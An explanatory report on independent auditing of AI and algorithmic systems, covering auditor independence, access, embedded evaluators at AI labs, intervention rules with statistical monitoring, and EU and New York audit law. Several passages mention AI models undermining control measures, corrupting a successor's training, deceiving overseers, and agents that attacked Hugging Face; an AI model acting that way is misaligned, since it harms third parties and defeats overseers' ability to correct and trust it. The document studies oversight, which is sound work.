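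An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is incomplete evidence of compliance with the AI Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the standard with the quality management duties in Article 17. It found nothing in the standard on a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents under the Act or communicating with the authorities. The standard does cover design, testing and data management, but organisations can select which of these controls apply to them. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in customers wanting EN 18286 as well. However, the Commission reached a similar view. Its *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why the Commission asked for a new standard. The certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity.

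Bayes' rule applies to a certificate as it does to a pass in an audit. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 90% of companies with sound systems could get a certificate, and so could 70% of companies with faulty systems. A reader who was 80% confident that the lender's model was sound would be about 84% confident after seeing the certificate. To estimate the real rates, someone would have to compare the later failures of certified companies with those of similar companies that never sought a certificate.

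EN 18286 has the same limitation despite its legal status, because it too is a management standard. Following it gives a lender a legal advantage under Article 17, but the lender still needs the loan file to check whether borrowers rated at a 5% risk of default do default 5% of the time.

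## Who checks, and what they are allowed to see

Someone outside the lender has to recalculate the figures from its loan file. That auditor needs enough access to find faults and the freedom to report them. Auditors often have only one of the two. Some can publish freely but see very little, and others have extensive access but need permission to publish.

### Four kinds of independence

A company can influence an audit by paying the auditor, choosing the auditor, limiting what the auditor examines, or controlling what the auditor publishes.

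| Independence of | The auditor has it if | What the lender could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the lender | Hint that next year's contract depends on this year's result |
| Appointment | Someone other than the lender chooses the auditor | Pick a firm with a reputation for leniency |
| Scope | The auditor decides what to examine | Leave out the decisions that loan officers changed |
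| Publication | The auditor can publish without the lender's consent | Shelve a bad report |

An auditor can have one kind of independence without the others. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. Transluce is taking no payment for its current work at OpenAI (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), but OpenAI approves the staff who do the work and decides what they see. Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer hires its own auditor but has to publish a redacted copy of the report.

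A narrow scope can make the other three kinds of independence worthless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. The law requires audits, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

A company that chooses its auditors and decides what to publish can also hire several auditors and release only a favourable report. Suppose the lender's system is faulty and the lender secretly hires three auditors, each of whom catches 90% of faulty systems. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the system is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If one does, the lender publishes that report, and readers assume that a faulty system had only a 10% chance of passing. If each auditor catches only half of faulty systems, the chance of at least one pass rises to 88%.

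Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They would also make auditors disclose financial relationships and require a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They consider research into new ways of paying auditors urgent, since a company that pays for its own audit has obvious influence over the auditor.

### The Gujarat trial

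The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

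The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor replace a strict one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits, called back-checks, covered about a fifth of the readings.
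- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). The back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading would help the plant most.

A pass was weak evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 59 broke the limit and auditors flagged 7. Even if all 7 were over the limit, the other 52 violators passed along with the 41 plants that complied. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44%, and auditors caught at most 12% of violators.

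Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the reform is a much more convincing explanation for these differences than anything about the plants themselves. The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed. Central payment removes a reason to lie but gives an auditor no reason to be careful, so the back-checks probably mattered too. If checkers repeat a random fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none is rechecked.

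A financial regulator could copy the scheme for lenders with few changes. It could charge every lender a levy, assign auditors at random, and have a second team recalculate a fifth of the results. These back-checks would be easier than in Gujarat, because a preserved loan file doesn't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do.

The scheme is harder to apply to the largest AI developers. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and the pool is small. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's whole staff at about 35. Back-checks need a quantity that two teams can measure and a limit to compare it with. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay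 in a personal capacity.

Gujarat's plants also could not refuse an audit, and the regulator could punish them for what the auditor found. An AI company that takes part voluntarily could respond to a strict auditor by ending the audits. The trial is therefore good evidence that auditors, in AI as elsewhere, respond to who pays them and who checks their work, but its 80% figure doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI.

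### Outputs, internals, documents and staff

However independent the auditors are, what they can conclude depends on what they can see.

| Access to | What the auditor can do | A claim this can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send test cases and read the answers | The system fails this often on these cases | Whether it behaves differently elsewhere, and why it fails |
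| Model internals | Study the weights, raw reasoning and versions saved during training | A fault arose at this stage of training, or a good answer came from bad reasoning | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Documents | Read policies, logs, incident reports and earlier tests | The company's records match its stated procedures | Whether the records are complete and staff follow the procedures |
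| Staff | Interview the people who do the work | Daily practice matches the documents | Whether the people interviewed are candid and well informed |

Suppose the lender's loan officers have an unwritten habit of refusing anyone who has recently changed jobs. Neither a test of the model nor the lender's policy documents would reveal it. The decision log might show an odd pattern of overrides, but the quickest way to find the explanation is to ask an officer. The auditor would then check the answer against the log, because a statement from staff is not enough on its own.

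METR's reviews of Anthropic show how one kind of access can make up for another. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees, and tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this material. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models could automate AI research (METR, 2026). METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key areas.

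Giving auditors more material does not always help. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that handing an auditor a million documents is the same as handing over none, because the auditor can't get anything done. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell auditors what they are missing.

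Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before release, and a model that works against its developers could do damage during that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can test by questioning the model. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so Apollo concludes that a test of the final model could not have caught it. Apollo does external testing itself and gains from demand for it, but anyone can check its argument about timing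 against the history of the incident.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. The company also works with the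 biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Three weeks later METR published two reports that tested these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

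OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. They are examining whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
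- Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

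Three of the evaluators have published terms detailed enough to compare.

| Evaluator | What the company can remove or ask to remove | What the evaluator can reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November reports) | Any non-public information | That the company made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what staff said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | How the redactions affect its conclusions, and that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement |
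| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access it asked for and did not get, and whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because, if Apollo is right, the most serious risks may arise in those models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee can therefore learn about faults in internal models that Transluce can't disclose to customers or legislators in its published report.

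OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wanted time to fix the problems assessors found before the findings were published. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less so for a finding that customers need before they buy. If a report gave the date the company first received each finding, readers could at least see how long they had waited for it.

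OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms fall short of that. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would probably go elsewhere. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

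### Capture and redaction

Auditors who share an office with the people they audit may come to like them. Chiodo told Krywko that these auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and become reluctant to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo wants auditors to have access, above all, to people, and the conversations that reveal a company's blind spots also create friendships.

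Gyges argues that METR was too close to Anthropic from the start. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges counts as payment. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits to having no proof that the money was meant for METR. Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors have state backing, while Anthropic could ask METR to leave.

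That last point is the hardest to answer. METR could reduce its social and financial ties, for instance by leaving staff with close friends at Anthropic off the team, but only a law or a binding contract could stop the company from ending the arrangement. The November review is some evidence against outright capture, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. But the disagreement was mild, and the company would welcome the review's conclusion. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test.

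The companies have set limits on what they will redact. Amodei reserved the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but ruled out redacting a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar limit. Edwards still expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact at the outset has already lost the argument on safety.

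Anthropic's explanation partly supports Edwards. According to METR, the company said its November redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Keeping a research method from competitors is a commercial reason, although it can also be a safety reason if faster competitors make the whole field more dangerous. Either way, readers who distrusted METR's judgement could not use the redacted evidence to reach their own. But they could see how much was missing, because METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

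Without such access, evaluators would be freer to speak but would have less to report. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the conditions of a company's tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders who have only the released model may also know nothing about faults in internal ones.

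Some arrangements fall between these extremes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and would send the full report to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator. A regulator with both the full and public versions could check whether the company had kept its promise not to redact bad news.

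### Who counts as a qualified auditor

None of these arrangements settles who is competent to do an audit. In most places, anyone can currently offer an AI audit, and a reader may not be able to tell whether the auditor was careful.

California legislators have tried to change this with two measures, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose members testified at hearings on the measures. SB 813 calls on the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to establish standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a state commission to study licensing such auditors,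 and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

A register lets readers find out who an auditor is and gives the state a way to exclude someone. How much registration shows about an auditor's competence depends on the entry requirements. If the lender's auditor only had to fill in a form, registration would be no evidence that the auditor could spot defaults missing from a loan file. It would be much stronger evidence of that skill if the auditor first had to find planted faults in test files.

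The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, calls on AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members is to oversee the findings and the company's response. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore meet the accord's terms with a thorough examination, and another with a brief one by the firm that designed its controls.

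Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from rules that require accreditation. Her description of the gap is still fair, and OpenAI's programme is an example of it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. He finds this claim plausible, even though the terms fall well short of Altman's earlier promise.

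Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the assessors' quality. She also wants teams to combine technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with assurance professionals, who can examine controls and evidence. Chiodo argues that every role in the development team needs a counterpart in the audit team, because otherwise nobody can audit it. Few organisations could staff such a team for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties, so that an information security expert wouldn't also have to qualify in biology.

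### An auditor for the auditors

Accountants once relied largely on reputation and their own profession to keep them honest. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition cites this as proof that a single case can destroy an auditor. It also shows the weakness of relying on reputation, since Andersen had a great deal to lose and approved the accounts anyway. The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them.

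Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could change its methods as fast as the industry changes, but the government would have final approval of its standards. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are.

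Such a body could repeat a random share of each auditor's tests, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. It could also give auditors systems with known faults to measure how often they find the faults and how often they raise false alarms. It would need access to the same confidential material as the auditors, which companies already hesitate to share with one outsider. It would also compete with auditors and AI companies for the few people who can do the work. Staff who hoped to join one of those AI companies later might be lenient with its auditor.

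Cotra suggests a check that needs no new institution, which is for evaluators to publish their evidence and methods as well as their verdicts. Other scientists can then judge which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR tried this when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, although it did not share its prompts or code. Its November assessment of Anthropic shows the limit of the approach. The company had redacted most of the best evidence, so only someone with access to the unredacted report could judge whether METR had read that evidence correctly.

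## From finding to action

An audit report gives little assurance about next year if the lender can ignore it, even when an independent auditor with good access has found a fault. Suppose a sound model has a 3% chance each month of developing a serious fault, perhaps because a data supplier changes a format. If nobody repairs such faults, the chance that the model is still sound after a year is 0.97¹², or about 69%. A monthly check that catches half of the faults present doesn't change that figure if the lender ignores the results. If the lender repairs every fault the check finds, the chance that the model is sound just after the twelfth check is about 97%.

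Outsiders can sometimes impose a consequence for a failed test when the lender has no rule of its own that does so. If a bank will stop buying the lender's loans after a failure, the lender has a reason to repair the model.

### The parts of an intervention mechanism

An intervention mechanism is a rule, set in advance, that ties a finding to an action. A complete mechanism has six parts. The lender's mechanism below concerns early arrears, meaning a missed payment in the first three months of a loan.

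| Part | The lender's rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 130 or more cases of early arrears among one month's 5,000 new loans | Staff see the result first and then decide whether it is bad |
| Trigger | Software compares the count with the threshold every month and sends an alert | Nobody looks |
| Person with authority | The head of credit risk, or a named deputy | The analyst who sees the problem cannot change how the lender lends |
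| Action | Loan officers check by hand every approval close to the cut-off score | Managers hold meetings while the model keeps deciding |
| Deadline | Manual checks start within two working days; the head of credit risk finds the cause within 30 days | The investigation never ends |
| Re-test | Someone who did not make the repair repeats the failed check on new loans | The lender assumes that the repair worked |

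The person with authority to act may have reasons not to use it. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans will be slow to restrict lending. The lender can reduce this problem by setting a default, such as returning to the previous version of the model if nobody has explained the arrears after 30 days. The manager then has to justify keeping the current version.

### Correction, restricted use, rollback and withdrawal

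The mildest action is to correct the fault while the model stays in use. This suits a fault with a known cause and limited harm, such as monthly incomes that staff entered as yearly ones. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that companies often have to correct deployed systems faster than they can retrain the whole model, so they need smaller updates. Correcting the model does not help people it has already treated wrongly, so the lender would also have to find the applicants it refused because of the income error and decide their cases again.

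Restricting the model's use keeps it away from the cases it handles badly. If it underestimates risk for borrowers under 25, loan officers could decide those applications themselves. If a tenth of the 100,000 yearly applications came from people under 25 and each took half an hour, this would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time officers.

In a rollback, the lender returns to an earlier version of the model. This works well when an update caused the fault, provided the lender kept the old weights, data-preparation code and settings. It does not help if the cause lies outside the model. If the credit bureau's data changed, for example, version 6 would receive the same bad figures as version 7.

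Withdrawal ends a system's use altogether. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Twitter, which used an algorithm to crop photographs for previews. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team found that it favoured white faces, and the company stopped using it for most previews. Twitter could simply show the whole picture instead, but a lender that withdrew its credit model would have to decide 100,000 applications by hand or stop lending, which would hurt applicants as well.

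Because some responses have much more serious consequences than others, the lender can set several thresholds. A slightly unusual month might justify an investigation, but withdrawal would require much stronger evidence.

### A monthly check on early arrears

The lender approves 5,000 loans a month and expects 2% of them, or 100, to fall into early arrears. If borrowers fall behind independently, the standard error of that count is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 9.9. A month with 130 cases is therefore about three standard errors above expectation. If the true rate were still 2%, a count that high would occur in about one month in 500.

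However, the lender checks every month, and each check can raise a false alarm. The table shows how the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks, even when the true rate stays at 2%.

| Alarm threshold | In one month | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cases | 2.7% | 28% | 81% |
| 130 cases | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

A threshold of 120, about two standard errors above expectation, would almost certainly disrupt a sound lender with a false alarm within a few years, although it looks reasonable for a single test. Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. Even with a limit of 130 cases for each of 20 groups of borrowers, the lender would have nearly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm a year if the groups' results were independent. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

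Raising the threshold makes real faults harder to detect. Suppose the true rate rises to 2.4%, or 20 extra cases a month. Each month would have only about a 19% chance of reaching 130 cases, so the alarm would take five months on average to go off.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks by adding up evidence from month to month. The lender starts with a score of 1 and chooses a rate that would worry it, say 2.5%. Each month it multiplies the score by the probability of that month's result at a rate of 2.5%, divided by its probability at 2%. For *k* cases of arrears, the multiplier is

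(0.025 ÷ 0.02)ᵏ × (0.975 ÷ 0.98)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

An ordinary month with 100 cases multiplies the score by 0.06, a month with 120 by about 6, and a month with 130 by about 60. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with €1 and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The lender can therefore raise an alarm at a score of 20 and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however many months it checks. Two months in a row with 120 cases raise the score to about 38, which triggers the alarm even though neither month reached 130.

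After six ordinary months, the score in this version is so close to zero that a new fault would take a long time to raise it again. The lender can fix this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls lower, which statisticians call a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. This changes the guarantee, because any test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. With these figures, a false alarm would occur about every ten years, compared with every forty years for the simple threshold of 130, but the test would detect a rise to 2.4% in two to three months instead of five.

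Neither method identifies the cause of an alarm. In a recession many borrowers fall behind together, so the standard error of 9.9 would be too small and a high count might be weak evidence of a problem with the model. The figures also arrive late. The lender has the full count for January's loans only at the end of April, by which time it has approved about 15,000 more. It should therefore also watch quantities it knows at once, such as the average income in applications and the share of applicants it approves. A mix-up between monthly and yearly incomes would show up in both on the first day.

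Vadlamani and colleagues want all auditors to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, update the estimate as data comes in, and intervene when the risk becomes too high.

### Findings that expire

A monitoring rule detects changes in results, but some changes to the system should make an audit finding expire before any bad results appear. The auditor can list the facts each finding depends on, so that the finding expires when one of them changes. For example, a higher cut-off score would end the finding on approval rates for men and women but not the one on calibration, while a new supplier of credit data would end both and a new design for the decision letter would end neither. These expiry rules can be stricter than the legal test for a substantial modification.

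Findings also need an end date, because borrowers and the economy change even when the software doesn't. But an end date alone doesn't account for changes to the software. New York City's hiring law forbids employers to use a tool more than a year after its last audit. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compared reports from 2023 and 2024 and could not tell whether the tools had changed in between, because the reports gave no version numbers. A supplier could replace its model the day after the audit, and the employer's report would still be officially valid for a year.

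Companies can create and change AI agents within minutes, so even a long list of expiry conditions may be impractical for them. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that assurance should follow cybersecurity, where companies replaced occasional checklists with continuous monitoring. Their framework breaks each claim into checks that software can repeat, records a pass or fail for each, and combines the results into a current verdict on the system and the organisation. To show that this is possible, they mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They also compared thirteen existing frameworks and found them too dependent on documents and manual work, but they designed the scoring scheme on which their own framework did well. They have not yet shown that continuous checks find more faults, and repeating a check more often does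 not help if it measures the wrong property.

### Four duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains several parts of an intervention mechanism, spread over four articles.

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs a high-risk system so that people can understand its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system |
| 72, post-market monitoring | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
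| 20, corrective action | A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act immediately corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it, and informs the organisations that use it |
| 73, incident reports | The provider reports serious incidents to the national authority, in general within 15 days of learning of them |

Article 14 gives the person authority to stop the system, but that authority is of little use if they never exercise it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The lender could test its loan officers for this bias by slipping a few plainly wrong recommendations into their work and counting how many they overrule.

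Article 73 shortens the deadline to ten days after a death, and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The lender's 130 cases of arrears would probably not count as a serious incident, since the losses fall mainly on the lender. But the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the lender might have to report a model that unlawfully refused women. While it investigates, the lender must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause. A lender that rolls back to version 6 should therefore keep an intact copy of version 7.

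None of the four articles sets a numerical threshold or requires a re-test after a repair. Article 20 applies when the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act, and a provider that has never defined "appropriate" accuracy can put off that conclusion for a long time. The lender has to add the threshold and the re-test itself, and the monitoring plan under Article 72 is the natural place for them. The lender's supervisory authority can then compare what the lender did with what it had promised.

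### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to answer their auditors in writing. Its strictest rules apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. The Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Each company in the group must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must make recommendations wherever an opinion is not positive (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report on what it will do. The choice of action is largely its own, since it may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures.

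Almost every platform has failed on something. In the first round, which covered 19 services in 2024, only Wikipedia's report contained no negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that published reports had negative opinions. A benchmark study by KPMG (2026) counts each opinion separately and finds a much smaller proportion of bad results. Negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The two counts are compatible because an auditor gives an opinion on each of many duties, and a single negative opinion puts a platform among those that failed on something. KPMG reports that content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round.

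The improvement may be partly real, but KPMG audits platforms itself, and the percentages in its study add up to 100% without a category for opinions that auditors withheld. A duty could therefore no longer count as negative because the auditor stopped giving an opinion on it.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 audit reports, focusing on platforms' duty to assess and reduce risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health. Most auditors checked only whether the platform had a documented process. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on this duty. It found basic gaps in X's analysis of how its recommendation software and advertising contributed to risks, and X could not produce an assessment it claimed to have made.

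X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission, already investigating the same duties, might reach a different view. The next year X hired another auditor, BDO. Under guidance from an industry group BDO belongs to, auditors should in many cases withhold an opinion on any duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. BDO followed the guidance, so X no longer had a negative opinion on those duties. Auditors had withheld opinions on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the same guidance in the first round. The guidance protects auditors from contradicting the regulator, but leaves readers without an opinion on the duties where the regulator has most reason to suspect a fault.

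Readers also have little help checking a company's replies. In the audit report X (2025) published, the auditor states that it gives no assurance on X's separate implementation report. The mechanism therefore includes no re-test before the next yearly audit, which a different firm may carry out.

The Commission can fine companies, which auditors cannot do. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but Albert stresses that such decisions rest on the Commission's own legal findings, and the investigation into X's handling of wider risks was still open. The Commission took longer with Meta. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and announced its preliminary conclusions on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission believes that the risk of such advertisements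 stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk reports, and that Meta failed to learn from experience. Meta can still contest these conclusions, but if the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared platforms' first and second risk reports and also found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Liberties had published recommendations between the two rounds. The third round appeared at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of the reports, which should make it easier to see when an auditor repeats a recommendation that a platform has ignored.

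### Face analysis after a public audit

The best-known evidence that an audit can change products comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 the Gender Shades study named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ and published their products' error rates. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

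| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, so the improvement did not come from making results worse for everyone else.

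Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much they improved without being named. The named companies might also have tuned their products to one set of photographs. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) offer evidence on both points in *Saving Face*. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on pictures of 80 celebrities. By then the re-test had publicly named Amazon as well. In gender classification, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. The improvement therefore carried over to new photographs and was not simply an industry-wide trend.

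The improvement in gender classification did not carry over to other tasks. When the same products guessed people's ages, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors publicly measure. They add that an audit can make a harmful task look respectable. For example, a more accurate gender classifier still misclassifies people who are neither men nor women.

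### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to produce a similar effect by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median. The law sets no pass mark, not even the four-fifths rule, and does not require an employer to fix a tool that does badly. Lawmakers hoped that publishing the results would help applicants avoid unfair employers and help employers choose better tools.

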